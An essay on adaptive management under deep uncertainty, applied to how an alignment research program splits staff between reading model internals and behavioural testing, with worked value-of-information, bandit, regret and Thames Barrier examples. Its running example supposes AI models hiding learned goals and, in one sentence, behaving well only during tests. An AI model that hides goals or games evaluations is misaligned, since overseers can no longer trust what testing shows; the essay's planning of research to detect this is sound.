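# How alignment research programs can learn and adapt under deep uncertainty

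## What would it mean for an alignment agenda to be adaptive?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, a definition close to the one in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025). Anyone who runs or funds such research has to commit people to it for years, because researchers need time to learn a method and improve it. Whether their effort is worthwhile depends on what future AI systems turn out to be like, which nobody knows when the researchers are hired.

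A research agenda is a stated set of problems, methods and reasons for expecting the work to help. A program is an organization, team or funder that divides people, money and computing power among lines of research. Reallocation means moving any of these resources from one line to another. An agenda can be detailed and well argued but still omit what finding would lead the program to drop part of it. Adaptive management, a method ecologists developed for fisheries in the 1970s, is largely a way to identify such findings.

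Suppose an alignment program employs 20 researchers. Some work on line A, reading an AI model's internals to find hidden goals, which the model learned in training but does not reveal in its behavior. The rest work on line B, testing and shaping behavior. Hypothesis H1 is that current methods for reading internals will still work on future models, and hypothesis H2 is that they will not. If H1 is true, line A should get a large share of the staff, because it could catch what behavioral tests miss. If H2 is true, years spent on those methods will achieve little. The researchers disagree about which hypothesis is true, but the program still has to assign each of them to a line.

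### Deep uncertainty

Some of what this program does not know is harmless. Past records show how often its computers break down, so it can budget for repairs. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of calculable risk from uncertainty. Other questions, such as whether a published result will hold up when a colleague repeats the experiment, have no long record, but people can agree on rough odds and act on them.

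H1 and H2 are harder. One researcher thinks H1 is very likely, another thinks it is unlikely, and no set of past cases settles the matter. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities to use in it. The definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), taken from a 2003 study by Robert Lempert and two co-authors, also covers disagreement about how much the various outcomes matter.

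Not everyone uses the phrase so broadly. For Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, uncertainty is deep when people do not know what they do not know, and they advise against adaptive management in that case. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary. Marchau and colleagues split their deepest level into situations where people can still describe many plausible futures and situations where they know only that they are ignorant. Adaptive management needs at least some describable futures, since nobody can test a hypothesis that nobody has written down. H1 and H2 pass that test. A danger that no one has yet thought of does not. (Where people can describe the futures but will not agree on odds, planners also have robust methods, which look for plans that do acceptably in most of them.)

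### How the idea arose

In the late 1960s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters began holding workshops where they built computer simulations of natural resource problems with scientists, managers and policy staff. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) recalls dozens of these workshops, on subjects from Pacific salmon to ski resorts in the Austrian Alps, and says they all ran into the same problem. The processes that mattered most for prediction had effects that showed only over large areas or long periods, and few scientists studied them because the experiments were expensive and slow to produce publications.

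Walters and Ray Hilborn borrowed a way to state the problem from control engineering, where "adaptive" or "dual" control means steering a system and learning about it through the same actions. Fishery managers at the time usually fitted a curve to past data, calculated the best harvest from it and followed the result. *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1975) pointed out that this could hold a fishery at a level that was not the best, while producing no data from which to find the best one.

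Their test case was sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia. Over the range that managers had allowed since 1939, more spawning fish meant more offspring four years later, roughly in proportion. One curve that fits this record bends downward at higher numbers, which would make extra spawners a waste. Another levels off without falling, which would mean that the river could yield more if managers let more fish spawn. Another season at the usual level would do little to show which is right. Some biologists objected to trying higher numbers because fishermen would lose catch in the meantime and because they believed basic research could answer the question without disturbing anything. Walters took the loss to fishermen seriously, but he thought basic research would not be enough, because small local studies could not show how disease spreads through a crowded spawning run or whether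 surplus fish would colonize empty streams.

*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978), a book by twelve authors including Walters and Hilborn, brought the work together. It opens with a list of "myths" of environmental planning. The last is that an assessment should eliminate uncertainty about what a project will do. The same year, Walters and Hilborn used the new term "adaptive management" in the title of their paper *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management* (1978). The term spread much faster than the practice. *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* covers more than 100 attempts, most of which never ran an experiment.

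### The cycle, step by step

Adaptive management is repeated decision making designed to reduce the uncertainty that makes the best action unclear. It does not try to answer questions whose answers would not change what a program does.

Williams and Brown's *Adaptive Management* (2013) divides the work into two phases. In the deliberative phase, the people with a stake in the decision first agree on objectives. The 20 researchers might agree that they want a dependable way to catch a hidden goal before a developer releases an AI model. If some of them mainly want to understand neural networks, it is better to find that out now, because the same result could count as success for one group and failure for the other. Next they list their options, the possible ways to split staff between A and B. Then they write down rival models. "Model" here means an account of how actions lead to outcomes,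 not an AI model. H1 and H2, once filled out with detail, are two such accounts. Finally they choose indicators to monitor, which are quantities whose values bear on a hypothesis or a decision. The program could track how often line A's tools find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a test system.

The iterative phase uses these parts in a repeating cycle. Before a new and larger AI model arrives, the researchers record what each hypothesis predicts. Under H1, the tools will find the planted goal about as often as before; under H2, they will find it much less often. The researchers divide staff between lines A and B based on what they currently believe, do the work, run the test and compare the result with both predictions. The hypothesis that predicted better gains model weight, which is the current probability given to one of several rival models. Two colleagues who start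 with very different weights can still agree on which results should raise or lower each weight. The program then keeps or revises the staff split. It can also set a decision trigger in advance, a level of an indicator at which it will take a named action, such as moving some of line A's people to line B.

Denali National Park in Alaska has run a cycle of this kind for golden eagles. As Williams and Brown describe it, park staff had to decide each year how many nesting sites to close to hikers, without knowing whether hikers did any harm. They wrote three models, in which hiking had no effect, a moderate effect or a substantial effect on whether eagles occupied a site and bred there. Observers visit the possible nest sites every season, and staff compare the counts with the three forecasts. The models that forecast better count for more in the next year's closures, so the park can act while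 it is still learning how much hikers affect the eagles.

A manager with several similar lakes or forest plots can learn faster by treating them differently at the same time. Williams and Brown also note a political advantage, because parties who disagree can each see their preferred treatment tried. Running lines A and B side by side only partly resembles this design, since a manager can learn something about one lake from another, but success on line B provides almost no evidence about whether H1 is true.

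### Passive and active adaptive management

That last point makes the choice between passive and active adaptive management important for research programs. Passive adaptive management means taking the action that looks best now and updating on whatever one observes. Active adaptive management means choosing actions partly for what they will reveal. *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) describes a passive manager as one who builds a single best model from past data and acts as if it were correct. An active manager considers several models and balances expected short-term results against the long-term value of knowing which one is right. Decision theorists have formulas for this value of information, which is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning something.

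Suppose the program's leaders lean toward H2 and put all 20 people on line B. Even if the work goes well and they watch the results closely, they won't learn whether they are wrong about line A, because H1 and H2 predict the same results for line B. Walters and Holling raise this objection to passive policies, arguing that managing a system as though the wrong model were true can make it impossible to tell the wrong model from the right one. An active program would keep a few people on line A to run a definite test on the newest AI models, even if its leaders expected the test to fail. It would give up the work those people would have done on line B.

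The trap does not arise, though, when leaders lean toward H1 and staff line A heavily, because they will find out soon enough if the methods stop working on new models. In that case the action that looks best is also the informative one, so a passive policy is enough for the program to learn what it needs.

Passive policies also tend to make the effects of management hard to separate from those of a changing environment. Walters and Holling report that after more than 50 years of monitoring some fisheries, experts still argued bitterly over whether fishing or natural conditions had driven the declines. A program that slowly adds people to line A while AI models are changing would have the same difficulty. If its tools found more planted goals, it would be hard to tell whether the tools had improved or the new models were easier to read.

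The Florida Everglades are a real example. Starting in 1985, managers released water into the national park in a more natural seasonal pattern, based on the single hypothesis that wading birds had declined because that pattern was missing. Walters and Holling named two other explanations that the plan did not address. Some birds might have moved their nesting to the Carolinas, or the birds might have declined mainly because marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected, had been drained. If either was true, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the experimental area would not show why.

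Later writers have blurred the distinction. *Adaptive management* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012) compared the definitions in papers from 2009 and found that some used "active" to mean trying several actions at once, and others to mean making learning an explicit aim. The second meaning is closer to the original and suits research better, because a program can learn deliberately from one well-chosen test.

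### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The discussion so far takes the objectives, options and hypotheses as given. Single-loop learning is adjusting actions within a plan, as when the program moves people from A to B because H2 now seems more likely. Double-loop learning is revising the plan's goals, options and assumptions. The researchers might conclude that hidden goals were the wrong thing to worry about, that they should add a research line C, or that H1 and H2 are a bad pair of hypotheses because the tools read some parts of a future model but not others.

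*Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) credits the terms "single-loop learning" and "double-loop learning" to the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Its example is alligator management in Florida, where the original aim was to prevent a decline in the population. After alligators multiplied and residents complained about them, the aim became keeping the population within 25% of its 1980s level, a change that better counting under the old aim would not have produced.

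Double-loop learning carries a risk, because a program that rewrites its objectives whenever results disappoint can never be shown to be wrong. This is a good reason to follow Williams and Brown's recommendation to interrupt the ordinary cycle periodically and test the plan's elements against criteria for change. In practice, revising objectives too rarely seems to be the more common fault, since Johnson and Pine judge that most adaptive programs achieve single-loop learning at best.

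### What the term excludes

Monitoring alone does not make a program adaptive, although Williams and Brown report that many managers believe it does. An alignment team that scores every new AI model on a hundred tests is still not adaptive if no score would change who works on what.

Trial and error is closer, but it lacks the rival predictions. Early choices are mostly haphazard, and later ones repeat whatever seemed to work. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) places adaptive management between trial and error and the laboratory experiment, because managers in the field cannot control conditions as a laboratory can, but they monitor systematically to detect surprises. Trial and error also has preconditions. For Holling, the trial must leave someone alive to learn from it, must not change the environment irreversibly, and must leave the experimenter willing to start again. In 1978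 Holling doubted that modern technology met these conditions. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant to the point of failure, for example, but not the whole plant. An alignment program can safely be wrong for a year about how to divide 20 researchers, but it cannot safely learn about hidden goals by releasing a powerful AI system and waiting to see what happens.

Johnson and Pine insist that refining a model in the hope that the best policy will eventually emerge is not adaptive either. The researchers could spend years writing ever more careful essays about whether H1 is plausible, but at some point they have to try the tools on a larger AI model.

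The loosest claim to be adaptive is a promise to "stay flexible", which specifies no hypothesis, date or result that would lead to a change. Johnson and Pine describe restoration programs that call themselves adaptive but lack written alternatives, adequate monitoring or a rule for what will change if results differ from expectations. Years later, these programs have learned nothing from their data. In Rist and colleagues' review, the 15 papers that reported putting adaptive management into practice included, on average, fewer than five of the eight components that the reviewers drew from the founding texts. Repeating the management cycle was one of the components most often left out.

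A fixed plan can still be reasonable. Williams and Brown accept one when there is little doubt about what to do, when effective monitoring is impossible, or when results cannot change the decision. A program that has promised all 20 staff posts to named projects for the next five years is in the third situation, even if it calls its agenda adaptive.

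## How is the value of learning calculated?

Adaptive management values learning only for the better decisions it allows, so Walters warns managers against running experiments to satisfy their own curiosity at the expense of the people they serve. A research program has to apply this rule with some care because its findings are also its product. If outside developers use what line A discovers, that use counts toward line A's payoff. The value of learning is the extra gain from being able to reassign the program's own people afterward.

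### Updating the weights

Let q(k) be the weight on model k before an observation, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let Pₖ(x′ | x, a) be the probability, if model k is true, that a system now in state x will move to state x′ after the manager takes action a. Bayes' rule gives the new weight, q′(k):

q′(k) = q(k) Pₖ(x′ | x, a) / Σⱼ q(j) Pⱼ(x′ | x, a)

The denominator, summed over all the models, is the overall probability of what happened. Dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems* (Williams and Johnson, 2018) uses the rule in this form, and American waterfowl managers apply it to competing models of duck populations.

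Suppose the 20 researchers put a weight of 0.6 on H1 and plant a hidden goal in a new AI model. Their tools will find the goal with probability 0.8 if H1 is true and 0.2 if H2 is true. If the tools find it, the weight on H1 rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. If they miss it, the weight falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27.

If all the models give an observation the same probability, the weights don't change. This is why good results on line B are not evidence for or against H1. The rule also implies that the expected weight on a model after a test equals its current weight. The chance of finding the goal is 0.56, so the expected weight on H1 after the test is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, the same as before. Researchers who expect the test, on average, to make them more confident in H1 should already be more confident in it.

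### Acting and learning at once

The "dual" in dual control comes from the Soviet mathematician Feldbaum, who pointed out around 1960 that steering a system and learning about it often conflict, since the most informative action may give worse results in the short run. To choose well, the manager has to track both the system and their own beliefs about it. In Walters and Hilborn's salmon problem, the state therefore included the number of returning fish, the current estimates of how the stock reproduces, and the uncertainty of those estimates.

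Williams and Johnson write the general problem as a recursive equation:

V(x, q) = max over a of [ R(a, x) + λ Σ P̄(x′ | x, a, q) V(x′, q′) ]

V(x, q) is the total value the manager can expect from now on when the system is in state x and the weights on the models are q. R(a, x) is the immediate return from action a. The discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that comes a period later. P̄ is the probability of reaching state x′, averaged over the models according to their weights, and the sum covers every state that might come next. q′ is the set of weights that Bayes' rule would produce if x′ occurred. The manager picks the action that maximizes the expression in brackets.

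Because V appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to start with the last period, when there is no future to consider, and work backward. A passive manager differs from an active one only in replacing q′ with q, and so chooses as if today's beliefs would last, even though new data will change them.

It is easy to miscalculate the value of learning. Walters later wrote that he and Hilborn had made a mistake in their 1976 salmon analysis by tracking the estimates but not the true values behind them. Under that method, the best policy could be to wait for a favorable estimate and then collect data to make it more certain, even though a manager's confidence doesn't make the fish more productive. Tracking only the estimates is safe if the manager's summary contains everything the data imply about the true state, and Walters sets the proof as an exercise in his book.

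The other difficulty is the size of the calculation. Walters considered a simple fishery model with three unknown parameters and found that it needed ten variables to describe what the manager knew. With only five possible levels for each variable, there are 9,765,625 combinations to evaluate at every step. The calculation is much smaller for a program with two hypotheses, because a single number, the weight on H1, describes its beliefs.

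### Perfect and imperfect information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave the value of information its name and most of its formulas in 1961. The expected value of perfect information is what a manager would gain, on average, by learning which model is true before acting:

EVPI = Σ q(k) Vₖ(x) − V(x, q)

Here Vₖ(x) is the value of acting as well as possible when model k is true and the manager knows it. Most tests are less than perfect, so there is also an expected value of sample information. If a test can give results z, each with overall probability P̄(z), and result z would change the weights to q_z, then:

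EVSI = Σ P̄(z) V(x, q_z) − V(x, q)

The table below gives invented payoffs for the alignment program. Each payoff is the value of one year's work by all 20 people on the same line of research, measured on whatever scale the researchers agreed on.

| | If H1 is true | If H2 is true | Expected value when P(H1) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Line B | 50 | 60 | 54 |

Line B's results look the same under both hypotheses. They are worth a little more under H2, because no one can then get the same assurance by reading a model's internals, but the researchers cannot observe this difference in value directly.

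On current beliefs, the program should choose A, which has an expected value of 68. If the leaders could learn the truth first, they would choose A under H1 and B under H2, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. Perfect information is therefore worth 84 − 68 = 16. The two lines are equally good when P(H1) is 4/9, or about 0.44, and B is better when P(H1) is lower.

The planted-goal test described above is right 80% of the time. If the tools find the goal, the program stays with A. If they miss it, the weight on H1 drops to 0.27, which is below 4/9, so the program switches to B. The test raises the program's expected value by 6.8, to 74.8.

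If the test is right only 60% of the time, a bad result lowers the weight on H1 from 0.6 to 0.5, which is still above 4/9. The program would choose A whatever the result, so the test adds nothing, even though it provides evidence. For a test that is right with probability r, the gain is 46r − 30 whenever that is positive, which requires r to be above about 0.65. A program that can run only a weak test may do better to skip it or save its resources for a stronger one.

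The value of an answer also depends on how confident someone already is. Perfect information is worth only 4 to someone who puts 0.9 on H1 and 5 to someone who puts 0.1 on it, but about 22 to someone at 4/9, who is indifferent between the lines. Two camps that confidently disagree can therefore both think a test is hardly worth running, even though it is the only thing that could settle their argument.

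In wildlife management, the calculated values have often been small. *Value of information in natural resource management* (Williams and Johnson, 2015) examines hunting rules for pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard. Managers had nine population models, which combined three accounts of survival with three of reproduction. Learning which model was true would have improved results by only 3.0%. The value of partial information, which comes from resolving one source of uncertainty and leaving the other, was 2.2% for survival and 0.1% for reproduction, so managers who could fund only one study would gain more by studying survival.

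In the 2018 paper, managers of Florida scrub-jay habitat did not know whether intensive burning restored it better than routine burning. Perfect information was worth even less here, always under 1%. Watching one intensive burn at another site was worth less still, because the two models' predictions were too similar for a single burn to do much to distinguish them.

The alignment example is much more favorable, with a gain of 16 on a base of 68, but only because I chose payoffs that heavily penalize a wrong choice. Real payoffs might not be like that. Williams and Johnson stress that the figure measures the gain from learning more than the manager already expects to know, so a low figure does not imply that existing monitoring is useless.

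### When probing pays

Suppose the leaders give H1 a probability of only 0.4. Line B now looks better, with an expected value of 56 a year against 52 for line A. Suppose also that the program will run for two years, and that a year of work on line A would show for certain which hypothesis is true. A passive manager chooses B both times and expects 112. An active manager chooses A in the first year, expecting 52, and then picks the right line in the second, expecting 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, for a total of 128. Compared with the passive manager, the active manager gives up an expected 4 in the first year and gains an expected 20 in the second.

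Probing is worth less the longer the answer takes to arrive. Suppose a more skeptical program puts a probability of 0.2 on H1 and has ten years to run. Each year on A yields 22 less than a year on B, and each year after the answer arrives brings an expected gain of 10. The program gains 68 from the probe if the answer takes one year and 4 if it takes three, but loses 28 if it takes four. Discounting reduces the probe's value further, because the losses come before the gains. At 3% a year, the three-year probe loses about 5 instead of gaining 4, and at 10% it loses about 20.

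These numbers are for moving everyone to line A, but the payoff given up during a test is often the easiest part of the calculation to change. If payoffs rise in proportion to staff, and two people could run an equally good test while the other 18 stayed on B, the loss would fall from 22 a year to 2.2. Even a four-year test would be well worth running.

Ecological experiments tend to be slow and expensive. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reports that fish and other vertebrate populations usually take at least a decade or two to respond fully, and that experiments rarely look worthwhile at discount rates of 3% or more. For Pacific halibut, the experiment to separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment would have required heavy fishing while the stock was declining, which was too costly and risky. Walters responds to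 the discounting argument on ethical grounds, arguing that the present generation owes the next one better information as well as a healthy resource.

The results for Fraser River sockeye were more encouraging. Walters and Hilborn compared four policies under the two rival curves for the river's salmon. To decide how long each experiment should last, one of them secretly picked a curve and ran a simulation from it until the other, acting as the manager, could identify the curve. The table shows expected future catches in millions of fish, discounted at about 1% a year.

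| Spawners allowed each year | If the curve bends down | If the curve levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million, indefinitely (existing policy) | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

Allowing 1.5 million spawners beats the existing policy under both curves, so managers could prefer it without agreeing on how likely each curve was. Those probabilities matter only for the choice between 1.5 and 2.0 million. By these figures, the 2.0 million experiment is better when the probability of the downward-bending curve is below about 0.53, although the paper puts the threshold at 0.4. With a discount rate above 20% per salmon generation, Walters and Hilborn preferred the 1.5 million experiment unless that probability was below 0.2.

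Walters's book gives four conditions for a probe to be worth considering. The manager must be unsure which action is best, the choice must make a real difference to results, some actions must be more informative than others, and no single model can already be very probable. When these conditions hold, small adjustments are usually a poor way to learn. In one salmon model with a single unknown parameter, the best policy was either to ignore the uncertainty or to allow roughly twice the usual number of spawners. A small change was never best, for much the same reason that the 60% test was worthless to the alignment program.

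The 2015 goose paper points out that passive management often does nearly as well as active management. Walters reports that in 50 simulated salmon fisheries, active policies achieved on average 96.1% of the best possible yield and passive policies 90.4%. Most of the difference came from a few runs in which the passive manager kept the stock low and never collected the data that would have revealed the mistake. An alignment program that has abandoned line A runs the same risk, so an average over all programs would understate the value of a probe to that program.

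### Bandit models

Statisticians study a simpler version of this problem, called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull earns money and provides evidence about that machine. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, the gambler can calculate a number for each machine separately and always play the machine with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per round that the gambler would find exactly as attractive as trying the machine with the freedom to quit.

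For line A, if a year's work reveals the truth and p is the weight on H1, the index is:

[ (1 − λ)(20 + 80p) + 100λp ] / [ 1 − λ(1 − p) ]

When p is 0.2, line A's expected payoff in the first year is only 36. With λ at 0.9, its index is about 77, well above the 58 that line B is expected to yield, so a patient program should try A. With λ at 0.5, the index is about 47, so an impatient program should stay with B. The freedom to quit makes a line with a low chance of success attractive, but that freedom matters little to a program that hardly values later years.

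Gittins's result requires that the gambler plays one machine at a time, that the machines are independent, and that an unused machine stays as it was. An alignment program doesn't meet the first condition because it can split its staff, or the second because H1 affects the payoffs of both lines. The last condition fails too, because new AI models keep arriving whether or not anyone is working on line A. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle named problems of this kind "restless" bandits. His version of the index is a useful approximation, but computer scientists have since proved that finding the best policy is intractable in general.

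Restlessness means that a negative result goes out of date. Suppose a test shows conclusively that H2 is true of this year's AI models, but each year there is a 10% chance that the answer switches. After three years without a test, the weight on H1 has risen from zero to 0.24. A passive program would return to line A only after the weight passed 4/9, which takes ten years. A one-year test by two researchers in year three would lose about 2 units of value and add about 10 in the following year alone. Walters reached a similar conclusion about salmon whose productivity drifts, recommending a period of probing every 10 to 20 generations even when nothing seems to have changed.

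### Doing the sums before starting

Few agencies that adopt adaptive management make calculations like these. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus argues that managers should analyze the prospects for learning, and its likely value, before they commit to an adaptive program. There has to be a gap in knowledge that matters to the decision, a realistic chance of filling it in time, and room to change course afterward. The expected improvement also has to exceed the cost.

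Adjusting a policy over time has drawbacks beyond the expense of monitoring. Outside groups have to follow a decision for years instead of arguing about it once, and a policy that is always provisional can prolong a conflict. Doremus also worries that an agency might use the promise of later adjustment to put off an unpopular limit on fishing or logging, and that scientists might turn management into a research project. Requiring managers to explain in advance what they expect to learn, and what it will be worth, makes both harder.

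Doremus thinks people overlook the middle requirement. Adaptive management is most appealing when managers know very little, which is also when they have the least reason to expect quick answers. Around Chesapeake Bay, scientists estimated that it would take at least nine years to see how a change in farming practices affected the water. For the Gulf of Mexico, which receives runoff from the whole Mississippi basin, it could take decades. A program that must decide before the results arrive gains nothing by calling its first choice an experiment.

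Doremus says the analysis can be a short written account of the goals, a simple model of the system, the competing hypotheses and the likely cost of telling them apart, and it does not need precise numbers. For large or disputed programs, outside experts should review it regularly, since managers take critics more seriously when they expect to face them again. Doremus also argues that the adaptive process should not change the goals, because they are political choices and technical meetings exclude most of the public. This conflicts with Williams and Brown, who recommend double-loop learning, which also reconsiders the goals. The goals do need to stay fixed during each calculation, because the payoffs in the table have no meaning without them, but that doesn't require keeping the same goals at the next review.

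An unfavorable answer can also change, because an experiment can be redesigned to take less effort or risk less harm. Doremus suggests trying it on part of a system, simulating it beforehand, and agreeing in advance on how much harm would stop it. The skeptical alignment program could similarly look for a test that two people can run.

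## What can a planner do when the probabilities are not agreed?

The calculations so far relied on a probability for H1, and the 20 researchers do not agree on one. Johnson and Pine reserve adaptive management for decisions that come up repeatedly, where the manager has a fair amount of control and study or experience could reduce the uncertainty. They recommend other methods for "deep" uncertainty, but they use that term only for possibilities nobody has thought of, so disagreement over the probability of H1 does not rule out adaptive management for the alignment program.

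Bayes' rule can often lead people who start from different probabilities to the same decision. Suppose a skeptical researcher puts a weight of 0.1 on H1, a believer puts 0.9 on it, and both accept the earlier probabilities for the planted-goal test (0.8 under H1, 0.2 under H2). If line A's tools succeed on two new AI models in a row, the skeptic's weight rises to 0.64, which is above the break-even point of 4/9. If they fail twice, the believer's weight falls to 0.36, which is below it. In both cases, the two researchers then favor the same line.

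Disagreement about what a test means is a more serious problem. The skeptic might think that planted goals are easier to find than goals a model learns on its own, and that the tools would therefore succeed 70% of the time even under H2. It would then take 15 successes in a row to change the skeptic's mind, and the program has to assign its staff long before that. Planners have developed several methods for choosing in the meantime.

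### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. It starts with an existing plan. Suppose the program's leaders intend to put 15 people on line A for three years. They first list what has to be true for the plan to work, including things that seem too obvious to write down. For example, developers must keep giving outsiders access to their models' internals, and the tools must work on models that do not exist yet.

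The leaders then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the three years. Access to internals is both, because losing it would force such a change and a developer could withdraw it at any time.

For each such assumption, the leaders choose a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing, such as a developer's refusal to share its newest model. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as signing an access agreement now. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption's failure. For example, the leaders might keep five people on line B so that the program has experienced staff there if it has to move everyone to that line.

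This takes a few meetings and no mathematics, so even a small program can do it. However, it depends on people noticing their own assumptions, and outsiders are often better at spotting them. It also provides no way to decide whether to assign five people or ten to the hedge.

### Regret

A planner can size a hedge without probabilities by calculating regret, which is how much less a choice yields than the best choice would have. With the payoffs used earlier, if H2 is true, putting everyone on line A yields 20 and line B would have yielded 60, so the regret is 40. If H1 is true, putting everyone on B yields 50 and A would have yielded 100, so the regret is 50.

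If payoffs rise in proportion to staff and a share s of the researchers works on A, the regret is 50(1 − s) under H1 and 40s under H2. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, at s = 5/9.

| Staffing | Regret if H1 is true | Regret if H2 is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on line A | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All on line B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5/9 on A, 4/9 on B | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

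Rounded to whole people, that is 11 on A and 9 on B. Nobody had to estimate how likely H1 was, but the leaders did have to choose regret as their criterion. If they wanted the highest guaranteed payoff instead, they would put only 1/9 of the staff on A, about two people, for a payoff of 55.6 under either hypothesis. Both allocations are "robust" in a recognized sense, but they imply very different programs.

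### Robust decision making

Real decisions usually involve more than two possible futures. Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed robust decision making for problems too complicated to work out in a table. It starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails, rather than starting with a forecast and looking for the best plan given that forecast, as conventional decision analysis does.

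The analysts list the uncertain factors, the available options and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the conditions that the failures share, a step Lempert and his colleagues call scenario discovery. The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They need to discuss probabilities only at the end, and then only to decide whether the conditions that break the plan are likely enough to worry about.

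Suppose the leaders are considering the split of 11 and 9 and want a total payoff of at least 50. Line A's tools could find anywhere from none to all of the hidden goals in future models, so A's payoff could be anywhere from 20 to 100. Line B's payoff could be anywhere from 20 to 80, because future models might recognize tests and behave well only during them. If a computer tries combinations spread evenly over these ranges, the plan falls short in 37.5% of them. Nearly two-thirds of these failures occur where the tools find fewer than half of the hidden goals and line B's payoff is below 50. The plan fails in 95% of the combinations in that region.

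This weakness didn't show under the original two hypotheses because line B did reasonably well under both. The leaders might now add a line C that depends on neither method, such as work on limiting the harm an AI system could do, whatever its goals. The exercise is worth doing only when planners have many options to compare and cannot trace the consequences in their heads. The table is enough for a program with only two hypotheses and two lines.

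### Adaptive pathways

Robust decision making often leads planners to options that change over time, but it does not specify how to arrange them. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues published a method for doing so, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which developed from water management in the Netherlands.

Planners first work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting their objectives. A flood wall might fail once the sea has risen by half a meter. That could happen in 2050 under a fast projection or in 2090 under a slow one, but the wall's limit is the same in both. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore agree on what the wall can handle. The planners then draw a diagram like a subway map, on which each action is a line that ends where the action stops working. The stations are points at which they could switch to another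 action, and a route through the map is called a pathway. Good early actions leave several pathways open.

The planners also need to start switching before the current action fails. Suppose retraining staff takes a year, and the alignment program decides that reading internals is no longer worthwhile once its tools find fewer than 50% of planted goals. If the detection rate is falling by 10 percentage points a year, retraining has to begin at 60%, and if it is falling by 20 points a year, at 70%. The planners therefore need to revise this warning level when the decline speeds up or slows down, even if the 50% limit stays the same.

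### The Thames Estuary

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. It aims to protect London from the sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that operators close against storm tides, works with 330 kilometers of walls and embankments. The plan sets out several pathways to the end of the century and rules for moving between them.

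*Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021) reviews the plan's first ten years of monitoring. It covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The agency checks the indicators every five years and reconsiders the whole plan every ten. It can then switch pathways, revise its recommendations or move their deadlines. It expects to change only the dates for raising the walls, not the planned heights.

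The number of barrier closures is an example of an indicator that can lead to a decision. The agency wants no more than 50 a year on average, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Raising the walls upstream lets more high tides pass safely, so the barrier can stay open more often. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, the winter of 2013–14 had more than 50 of the 173 closures in the barrier's history to that point, and London's mayor asked publicly whether the existing plans were enough. Since the limit is an average, one stormy winter did not breach it. Averaging prevents false alarms, but it also makes a real change take longer to detect.

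The first full review ended in 2023 with several changes, which the Environment Agency describes in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of what to do about the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
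| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also reopened the nearly settled question of what to do about the barrier. In 2012 it favored either upgrading the barrier or building a new one farther downstream, at Long Reach. The review found the costs and benefits of the options to be much closer than before, so the agency kept all of them available. There are now seven, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Keeping them available has a cost, because until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all seven in an area where land is in great demand.

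The plan can clearly be revised, which has not been shown for most of the adaptive programs in Johnson and Pine's account. Its most expensive choice is still ahead and may come sooner than the agency expected. In August 2026 Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than anticipated. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, gives a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, which would bring the barrier to its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

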